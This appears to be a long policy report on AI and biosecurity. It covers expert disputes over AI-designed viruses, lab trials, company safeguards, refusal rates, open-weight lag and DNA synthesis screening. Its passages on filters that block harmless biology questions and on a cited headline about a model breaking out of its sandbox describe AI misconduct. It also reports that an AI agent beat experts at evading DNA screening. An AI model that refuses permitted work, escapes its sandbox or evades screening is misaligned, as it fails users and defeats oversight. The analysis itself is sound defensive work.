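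Plesa concludes that some of the most important experiments can't be run because the instruments don't exist. That is a stricter limit than the one described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, with experiments and trials limiting the speed. But Plesa wants to control a living cell precisely enough to cure disease. Causing harm may take much less control, so the lack of instruments probably slows medicine more than it slows misuse.

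Whole organisms are harder to predict than single molecules. A binding protein only has to bind its target, which researchers can test in a dish. A virus has to enter cells, copy itself and survive the host's defences, and a change that helps with one of these may hurt another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that sequences written by Evo 2, the newest of the models behind the virus study, often fail to reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. It also notes that a novel virus would probably need a combination of several other traits to be dangerous on a large scale, and novelty alone does not provide any of them.

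Testing such traits is expensive. Kaelber thinks manufacturing and animal tests were probably the most expensive steps in his example of the redesigned virus. He estimates that companies, governments and universities with strong laboratories could do work on that scale. He expects the necessary team and budget to shrink as the share of designs that work continues to rise.

Laboratory work also fails often. *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, a sceptical essay, argues that making a biological weapon takes many steps, several of which fail more than 10% of the time, and that these failures compound in time, cost and the risk of getting caught. The effect depends on whether the person can tell what went wrong. If ten steps each fail 10% of the time, an attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. Noticing each failure at once and repeating that step adds only about 11% to the work, whereas someone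 who finds out at the end and has to start again needs nearly three complete attempts on average, or more than eight if there are 20 steps.

The Virology Capabilities Test was designed to measure the ability to find the step that failed, and AI models score well on it. Good troubleshooting could therefore remove much of the difficulty that the essay relies on, without improving anyone's manual skills. The laboratory trial of novices gives reason to doubt that mid-2025 models helped beginners in this way, though they may help trained people more.

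Opinions differ on how long these limits will last. Teran expects the largest change to come from systems that design molecules, test them and retrain themselves on the results in a continuous automated cycle, perhaps between spring 2028 and spring 2031. Gains could then build on one another, and the need for laboratory skill might disappear. Kaelber expects automated laboratories for growing viruses to become more common only in the 2030s. The two forecasts overlap around 2030, but neither is backed by a track record that would justify a firm date.

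Some of the delays apply only to beneficial uses. A drug developer, unlike an attacker, has to show that a product is safe, make it consistently and take it through human trials. Both are slowed by the time cells take to grow, the shortage of data and the difficulty of making something that works at all. Slow progress towards cures is therefore weak evidence that harmful uses are equally far away.

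### What biologists disagree about

Specialists disagree less about today's AI than the public argument suggests. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks current chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on the risk but that models built for biology could change this, according to Enikos.gr's report of a *New York Times* analysis. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. Even Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the most worried specialists, writes that "AI isn't there yet". The dispute is about how long that will remain true and how much harm would count as a catastrophe.

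Claus Wilke, who develops AI for protein design at the University of Texas at Austin and has designed viruses on a computer, is the most confident of the sceptics. In a September 2026 essay, quoted at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, he accepts that somebody might one day cause some harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people. But he is quite confident that an attack killing millions is not a concern "for another few decades".

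His main reason is that viruses face trade-offs. Seasonal influenza spreads easily but is usually mild, while H5N1 avian influenza is severe but spreads poorly between people. Nobody has done the basic science needed to combine easy spread with severe illness, and he thinks the belief that AI could work it out without experiments is closer to religion than to science.

Wilke's point about missing experiments is stronger than his point about the trade-off. The trade-off is a pattern in natural viruses, and Wilke himself says only that it holds in general and has held so far. The point about missing experiments fits what is known about the limits on AI, but it implies only that someone has to do the science before AI can use it, not when that will happen. Researchers may do much of that work for good reasons, such as preparing for a pandemic. "A few decades" is also a specialist's forecast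 about AI in his own field. Wilke's knowledge of both AI and virology removes one common source of error, but a forecast that long needs more support than the current state of the science.

Wilke also argues that a virus of moderate lethality does the most damage, because people who are only slightly ill keep spreading it. He considers COVID-19 close to the worst case and doubts that anyone could design something more harmful. This offers some reassurance that an engineered virus would not end civilisation, but one as harmful as COVID-19 could still kill millions, far more than the 100,000 deaths that forecasters in the earlier surveys were asked about. How reassuring his argument is therefore depends mostly on his claim that designing such a virus is virtually impossible.

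Ramez Naam, who also doubts that AI's benchmark scores carry over to real work, thinks a doomsday virus is too difficult even for AI. Smith reports in Noahpinion that Naam held to this view when they talked, but began to agree with him more once they discussed defences. Kaelber thinks that some biologists who know AI and virus design well, including David Bellamy and Wilke, encourage complacency by being dismissive. An expert who is right that the most extreme outcome is very unlikely can still give people the wrong impression of milder ones.

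Esvelt asks his colleagues not to casually claim that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. In the passages from his September 2026 post that Smith quotes, he accepts that any one design may well fail, as most ideas in biology do. But a design tool that works only once in a thousand tries might be enough for someone who could make a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Esvelt says nobody has such a tool yet, though some researchers are trying to build one for legitimate purposes.

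The calculation is correct, but Wilke would dispute its assumption that the attempts are independent. If the designs all fail for the same reason, such as a piece of biology nobody understands, a thousand attempts are no better than one. Attempts also take work. In protein design, Kaelber considers a success rate of one in a thousand too low for one person to make meaningful progress in a year, and viruses are harder to make and test than proteins.

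A design counts toward the one in a thousand only if it does everything required of it. Suppose it must meet three independent conditions, each with a hypothetical 5% chance. One design in 8,000 would then succeed, and a thousand attempts would have about a 12% chance of at least one success. If each chance rose to 50%, as happened in protein design, one design in eight would succeed. Wilke's scepticism and Esvelt's alarm could therefore both be reasonable, only a few years apart. But nothing yet shows that success rates for whole viruses will rise as they did for proteins, which are much simpler and easier to test.

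Esvelt also cites his own experience, in which a language model combined facts from several specialities to describe a form of biological weapon he had not known was possible. He has good reason to withhold the details, so nobody else can judge the idea, and an idea is far from a working weapon. Still, he has spent years thinking about such threats, and if a model can surprise him, AI may help experts more than the trials with beginners could show.

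Writing in War on the Rocks, Kaelber sees the near-term danger as people using AI to alter existing viruses. He explicitly takes a middle position, rejecting both the idea that AI will invent a virus unlike anything in nature and the idea that it adds nothing to what the best experts can do. Tens of thousands of people have the practical skills to grow viruses, and many ordinary laboratories have the equipment, though the difficulty varies greatly from one virus to another. AI could make some of these people more capable without replacing them.

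Of the three positions, his fits the laboratory results best. The working AI-composed viruses were close relatives of a known one, and the redesigned gene-therapy virus was a modification. His reassurance is weaker because the finding that only close relatives worked comes from one family of models in 2025, and he expects the tools to improve. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US response to COVID-19 under President Biden, also thinks the good and bad uses are closely related. He told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that turning a gene therapy into something harmful takes only "a very small tweak". Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats. The tweak is probably harder than he suggests, because a gene therapy is not built to spread.

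Some of the disagreement follows professional lines. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their location while asking Claude for help with research that could make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, observed in *Anthropic Park 2* that people with backgrounds in security and public health mostly saw the disclosure as a serious warning, while academics tended to play it down, with one describing the work as basic research. Bias on both sides could explain this split, since academics lose the most from new restrictions and security specialists are trained to look for threats.

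Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, saw nothing in the five cases that required AI, but he thought AI put the work within reach of more people. The second point matters more for preparation, because the time available to prepare depends on when a capability becomes widely usable, not on when experts first had it.

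## How long AI testing and safeguards take

Laboratory trials are the most informative tests of AI in biology, but they are also the slowest, and developers release new models much faster than anyone can run a trial. Several companies have therefore added safeguards before they knew whether they needed them. These safeguards are among the quickest defences to build because most are software. But they protect only models that stay on a developer's servers, and open-weight models of similar ability have tended to follow within a year.

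### What it takes to test a model

The Active Site trial of novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work. AI companies launched four new frontier models (the most capable of their time) during the trial. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

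A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Dario Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The delay was unrelated to biology trials, but its six-week minimum is two weeks shorter than the laboratory phase of Active Site's trial.

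Money is a smaller obstacle than time. Righetti puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so the trial cost about as much as a benchmark. A benchmark has the advantage that researchers can rerun it on every new model, but it loses much of its use once AI beats the experts, which has happened within months on most biology benchmarks. Righetti thinks the main shortage is people who can organise a large trial well.

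Benchmarks become less useful as scores rise because, as Ho and Berg pointed out, low scores are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. Companies could rely on low scores until about 2025. Once a model has outscored the specialists, a higher score shows only that its lead has grown. Officials can't tell from the rise in virology scores since o3 whether beginners have become more capable.

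Righetti's solution is to combine the two kinds of test. Companies would keep running benchmarks on each new model, and researchers would run laboratory trials about twice a year to find out what the scores mean in practice. One trial could cover several companies' models, because adding a model is easy once the participants are there. (If everyone uses all the models, though, the trial measures their combined effect and cannot show which one helped.)

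Such trials need to be large to detect small effects. Righetti gives a 15-percentage-point increase in novices' success rate as an example of an effect that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial, another trial of that size would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a 15-point increase, but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a five-point increase. Researchers would need more than 1,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase. Several trials could therefore miss a small but real benefit from AI.

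The results would also come late. Suppose researchers start a trial every six months and take four months to run and analyse it. If a company releases a model at a random time, on average the next trial would start three months later and its results would come seven months after the release. Righetti accepts such a delay if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the model's safeguards afterwards. He does not accept it for releases that nobody can reverse, which rules out relying on later trials for open-weight models.

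Even regular trials would have to use harmless substitutes for weapons work. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that safety concerns often rule out even studying whether AI can help someone build a flu virus.

### Whether safeguards were ready in time

Developers can also have safeguards ready before a trial finds a problem. Righetti recommends this, and distinguishes the date when a company should start building safeguards from the date when it needs them to work. Anthropic and OpenAI both did something similar in 2025, though neither case was as clear-cut as it seemed at the time.

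Anthropic's first policy on dangerous capabilities, from September 2023, required stronger protections for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company put these protections, known as ASL-3, in place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. They include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous content. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for attempts to get around the first ones. In a later review, Anthropic credited the policy with pushing it to develop these methods.

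Twenty months passed between Anthropic's policy and its safeguards in May 2025. That is probably an upper estimate of the time needed to build the software, since Righetti thinks the classifiers took teams of engineers months to build. But lead time runs until the safeguards work, and in May 2025 they did not yet cover one large group of users. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not cover the platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback until April 2026. Counting to that date, the lead time was 31 months.

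About 50,000 people had used those platforms, in some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. This suggests little misuse, as far as Sonnet 5 could recognise it. But nobody would have noticed any misuse at the time, because the setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging.

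OpenAI's equivalent threshold, "High", covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help, and turned on the matching safeguards at launch.

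The safeguards were on time by OpenAI's own rating but three months late by the virology milestone, which o3 had reached in April without a High rating. The laboratory trial's results make it unlikely that o3 would have helped novices much, so the milestone was a poor signal of when the safeguards had to be ready, although OpenAI could not have known this in April.

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has looser restrictions for vetted users. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model to have reached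 CB-1 but not CB-2. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so the protections for CB-1 were already in place.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the lower level. It later said that a model had reached it. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models had been published by then, so the judgement must rest on other kinds of evidence.

The higher level is harder to test for, because it concerns work that only experts can attempt. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1 from outside, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Human evaluations can be much shorter than Active Site's trial, though. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research problems,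 involving either rare-earth chemistry or viruses that infect bacteria.

Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the time without it. However, no report so far has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and was bad at telling whether an idea was new. The estimates of time saved are opinions, and a test on paper can't show whether a design would work. But the low feasibility scores support Anthropic's view that the model can't yet replace a rare expert.

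Zvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher result would have changed its mind. He also doubted that this way of testing would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold in its August *Risk Report* (2026), and Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's definitions had become more detailed. More detail should help outsiders check a decision, but revising a threshold as a company's models approach it makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the safeguards were on time.

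Fable's filters already provide some protection against a CB-2 model, because they cover far more than weapons. But no filter would help if someone stole the model. One reason for the six-week delay was to better protect Anthropic's model weights, the files that make up a model. Amodei said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and he thought this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. It would be hard to argue from this that the safeguards for the next threshold were finished.

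### Refused questions and vetted researchers

A filter introduced before anyone is sure of the danger will mostly block people who mean no harm. Suppose that ten out of a million biology questions come from someone planning an attack, and that a filter blocks nine of those ten and 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions. If it blocked only 0.15% of the harmless questions, that would still be about 1,500. These numbers are invented, but any filter for a very rare kind of misuse has this problem.

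Anthropic accepted a high rate of wrong refusals to release Fable 5 in June 2026. The company admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Most people never ask about biology, so that average understates how often the safeguards affected those who do. The Irish Times reported that Fable passed "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model, Opus 4.8.

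Anthropic defended the trade-off in August, arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but it was already loosening the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports a cut of about 85% in biology blocks, with virology and toxicology still off limits. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2 in November. If the two cuts compound, the filters now stop about nine questions for every 100 they stopped in June.

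Anthropic says the November safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but it bases this on its own measurements. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, so the changes have probably helped students and patients more than virologists. The first big cut took only two months, which shows how quickly a company can adjust an existing filter.

The model that answers in Fable's place has changed too. By August it was Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, though Anthropic says it has less biological ability than Fable and can't help a malicious user as much. If companies keep upgrading the fallback model, more help will be available to everyone even if the filters on the best model stay the same.

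Companies are trying to spare researchers these refusals by verifying researchers' identities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations to apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI started its Rosalind Biodefense programme in May 2026 for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools, and extended access to government partners. Amodei has suggested that AI companies can "piggyback" on drug companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material.

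Vetting is sensible for large drug companies, whose staff already work under such rules. A small laboratory or a scientist without an institution may find it harder to qualify. Vetting also gives the strongest models to people who already have laboratory skills, and some specialists think these are the people AI could make dangerous first. Its effectiveness then depends on who does the checking. Anthropic's contractors had been vetted, and for eleven months that vetting was the main safeguard between them and an unfiltered model.

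### How much time open-weight models leave

None of these measures applies to a model that people run on their own computers. The measures therefore provide extra time only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. In November 2024, Epoch had put the lag at about a year, but it used a different method, so the lag has not necessarily shrunk. Amodei says that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind US ones. This is only a rough guide to the open-weight lag, because although many leading open-weight models are Chinese, some are not, and some Chinese models are closed.

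None of these figures measures biology, but the agents' scores on ABC-Bench allow a crude estimate of how far open models lag there. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, did worse at designing pieces of DNA than Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, so it was at least eight months behind on this task. However, it was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at programming a laboratory robot and level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from early 2026, though two other closed models did better. Results for one open model on two tasks can't establish a lag for the whole field, but they show that the lag can vary greatly between kinds of biological work.

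Most biological design tools are open-weight, so there is often no delay before people can use them without safeguards. A filter on a chatbot does not delay someone who can run these tools unaided, but it may still stop the chatbot from running them for someone who can't.

The first company to develop an AI ability usually spends a great deal on it, but the cost then falls quickly, and after a while many others can afford to match it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments should use this buffer to strengthen society's defences, because trying to permanently stop such abilities from spreading would be impractical and would require intrusive controls.

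The buffer fits easily into the formula for the margin. If preparation begins when a closed model first shows an ability, and the ability becomes widely usable as soon as an open-weight model matches it, then

margin = buffer − lead time

With a lead time of 20 months, the margin is minus 17 months if the buffer is three months and minus eight months if it is a year. These figures are pessimistic where a lack of laboratory skill still holds people back, because the ability then becomes widely usable some time after the open release. Unless something other than AI delays the ability's use, a defence with a lead time longer than the buffer has to start before the first model shows the ability. The hypothetical seven-month wait for trial results would also outlast a three-month buffer, so researchers might learn that a closed model was dangerous only after an open one had caught up.

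Holding back a model doesn't necessarily lengthen the buffer. If other developers make progress independently, they will release their open models on the same date. Restricting access helps more if other developers depend on the leading model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is trying to prevent illicit distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's answers. To the extent that open models catch up this way, stopping it would give everyone else longer to prepare.

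### Government testers

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University recommends that CAISI first decide which outcomes would be worst, then identify which AI abilities could lead to them, and only then build tests. It advises against copying the large, costly sets of biosecurity tests that AI companies already run, because broad testing can draw attention to less serious risks. Starting with the worst outcomes would help a small agency keep up with frequent model releases, but CAISI could miss a danger that its specialists had not thought of.

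CAISI's findings also have limited force. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points out that safeguards on frontier models in the United States are mostly voluntary, and that no comprehensive federal system requires review before a release or lets officials block it. The Belfer Center proposes licensed private auditors who would work to government standards. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block a release. Such powers would make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result, but they would not speed up the biological testing. A regulator with a few weeks to decide would have to rely on the same benchmarks and short expert exercises as the companies.

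Britain has put more money into testing. Its AI Security Institute has recruited from OpenAI and Google, and other countries are beginning to follow its example, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute was one of three outside organisations that tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026) describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models.

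In October 2026 the government gave the institute another £120 million, Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports. At $1.9 million each, that would pay for about 85 trials like Active Site's, or two a year for more than 40 years. The money also has to cover cybersecurity and everything else the institute tests, but the amount supports Righetti's view that a lack of money isn't what prevents regular trials.

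The government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on the same day. It will be an independent non-profit, and its first projects are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will therefore do more to help Britain respond to an outbreak than to establish whether a new model is dangerous. Its £100 million of public money is part of a £165 million initiative that also pays for surveillance and medical countermeasures.

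The "up to £200 million" from companies is in kind. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits will be valuable to a lab that plans to use frontier AI heavily, but they won't pay for laboratory staff or equipment. The Cabinet Office has not given an opening date or named the scientific advisory committee, so the lab's lead time is still unknown.

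## How long it has taken to require screening of DNA orders

A company that makes DNA can refuse a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer used to plan it, including an open-weight model with no safeguards. Some companies have screened their orders for more than 20 years, but no US federal law yet requires every seller to do so.

### How companies screen orders

A company usually begins by comparing the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes this process in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away.

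Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, members agree to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories that do legitimate research. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, have joined. But Gammack calls the arrangement largely an "honor system", because nobody outside the industry enforces it.

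Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers regard synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. AI can help with the earlier steps, but somebody still has to make the DNA. DNA makers are also easier to supervise than laboratories because there are far fewer of them.

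Screening may matter most for stopping people who already have laboratory skills, because a chatbot's filter does little to hold them back, but a DNA company can withhold the material. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate by Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people worldwide could assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, specialists thought that mandatory screening and strong safeguards on AI models would together remove most of the risk that AI added.

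### From a proposal to a condition on grants

The idea of screening DNA orders is older than today's AI. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported making poliovirus from its genetic sequence without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes early steps toward screening. The company Blue Heron Biotech had already agreed, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to test software that compared orders with the genomes of controlled pathogens. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order, licensing synthesis instruments and reagents, and creating a central clearing house to investigate suspicious requests.

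Two years later, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. He had consulted scientists to make the fragment as harmless as possible. That December, a US federal advisory board recommended that the government develop and mandate common screening standards, and require recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that met them.

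A government working group formed in 2007 preferred voluntary guidelines because officials could revise them as the science changed and would not have to set up a regulator. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* similarly argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change.

The government made little use of this flexibility. It announced the guidance in HHS's *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010), and according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, this was the first such guidance from any national government. The revised version did not appear until 2023, by which time the original was out of date. The industry consortium was also slow, updating its own protocol only once in its first decade. In February 2023, *Safety by design* reported that no government yet required companies to screen.

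President Biden changed course with an executive order on 30 October 2023, which led to a framework for federally funded research in April 2024. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the two dates planned for the federal framework. From 26 April 2025, recipients of federal money would have to buy DNA from companies that screened orders. From 13 October 2026, those companies would also have to check shorter sequences and look for ones that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they do not come from a listed pathogen.

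Nine days after the first date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August 2025. His order also called for tougher enforcement and for extending screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens.

The deadline passed without a replacement, and it was unclear which rules companies had to follow. Epstein and colleagues considered the old requirements cancelled. But on 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the second stage would begin eleven days later and that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

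The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026. Officials took 18 months to produce it instead of the planned three. It came 15 months after the deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new rules are stricter than the framework they replace. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesis machines from certified suppliers, who must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Companies vouched for themselves under the old framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening tools and test suppliers by imitating an attacker. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and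 be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

How long this took depends on the start and end dates used. The table uses two end dates. The first is the planned start of the first funding condition, which lasted nine days before Trump ordered its replacement. The second is the date the new policy takes full effect.

| Counting from | To April 2025 | To October 2027 |
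|---|---|---|
| Church's proposal, June 2004 | 20 years 10 months | 23 years 4 months |
| Advisory board's report, December 2006 | 18 years 4 months | 20 years 10 months |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | 1 year 6 months | 4 years |
| Trump's order, May 2025 | – | 2 years 5 months |

Until 2023, the government had chosen not to require screening, so most of the two decades does not count as lead time. Once it decided to require screening, it planned to have a first version in place within 18 months. The change of administration then added another two and a half years, although the resulting policy is stronger.

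This history doesn't support the claim that institutions are late because they believe specialists' forecasts about AI. The working group preferred voluntary rules for reasons unrelated to AI, and the later delay followed a change of president. A more accurate forecast would probably have made little difference before 2023. Since then, concern about AI has helped speed up work on screening requirements. The first funding condition was due to begin in the same month that OpenAI's o3 reached the virology milestone, so the original schedule would have been about right if the government had kept to it.

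### Laws that would cover every seller

The new US policy still covers only people and institutions that take federal research money. It says officials should encourage its use for all orders, but NTI found nothing in it that would make this happen. A supplier with both federal and private customers may choose to screen them all, while one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

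Congress could close this gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to screen DNA orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August and sent to committee.

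Mandatory screening of DNA orders has broader support than most proposals in this field. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of US DNA companies. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the letter asked Congress to act in its current session. By 12 November, neither the House nor the Senate bill had become law, and NTI was already proposing to aim for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

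Even a law passed early in 2027 would take time to have an effect. NTI wants Commerce to issue binding rules within a year of enactment, which would mean early 2028. Companies would probably then need time to comply, as they did under both federal policies.

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. They see this as a sign of momentum, and it is, but the count makes progress toward required screening look faster than it has been. Half of the 18 are reports, letters, strategies and announcements. Another five are bills, none of which had required every seller to screen orders.

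The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025 that would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders. Member states would audit companies, and fines could reach 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. If the EU meets that date and Congress doesn't act first, the EU may require all sellers to screen before the United States does.

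The UK published detailed guidance for both customers and suppliers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. New Zealand has a bill that would make screening mandatory, but it has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy in China or India. Their account of these countries is current to about March 2026.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Latest reported status |
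|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US national policy, 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Issued 15 months late, full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA sellers in general | Not passed |
| EU Biotech Act | All sellers and makers in the EU | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
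| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private companies | Stalled |

### How quickly researchers repaired the software

Engineers have fixed a weakness in the screening software much faster than governments have written rules for using it. Late in 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA encoding them. They worked privately with the software's makers on a fix and described it in a preprint in December 2024. *Science* published their study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

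Before the repair, the weakest of the four tools they tested missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 97% of the sequences thought most likely to have kept the original protein's function. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for one tool on all the sequences and the second is an average across tools on a smaller group. The researchers predicted function by computer and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned versions would have been harmful.

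The repair to the screening software took about a year, starting at roughly the same time as Biden's order on screening. The legal work will have taken four years by the time the new federal policy takes full effect. But the repair does nothing about sellers that don't screen at all. A legal duty to screen covers those sellers, though it does little good if the software misses the sequences it is supposed to find.

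In the benchmark tests by Liu and colleagues, the best AI agent did much better than human experts at getting a sequence past screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in AI agents and laboratory methods mean many current screening protocols may need further repairs. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, so they have reason to present screening as dependable. Yet they accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

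If each new weakness takes a year to fix and AI companies release stronger models every few months, screeners will often still be fixing one weakness when the next appears. They can shorten the delay by looking for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, as the Microsoft team did. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, which would make such searches routine.

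ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) proposes that Congress write the basic duty to screen into law and create a process for updating the standards without new legislation. This would answer much of the old case for voluntary rules, because the law would not fix the technical details in place. It would also protect the duty from a change of president, a protection the 2024 requirements lacked.

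### Objections to mandatory screening

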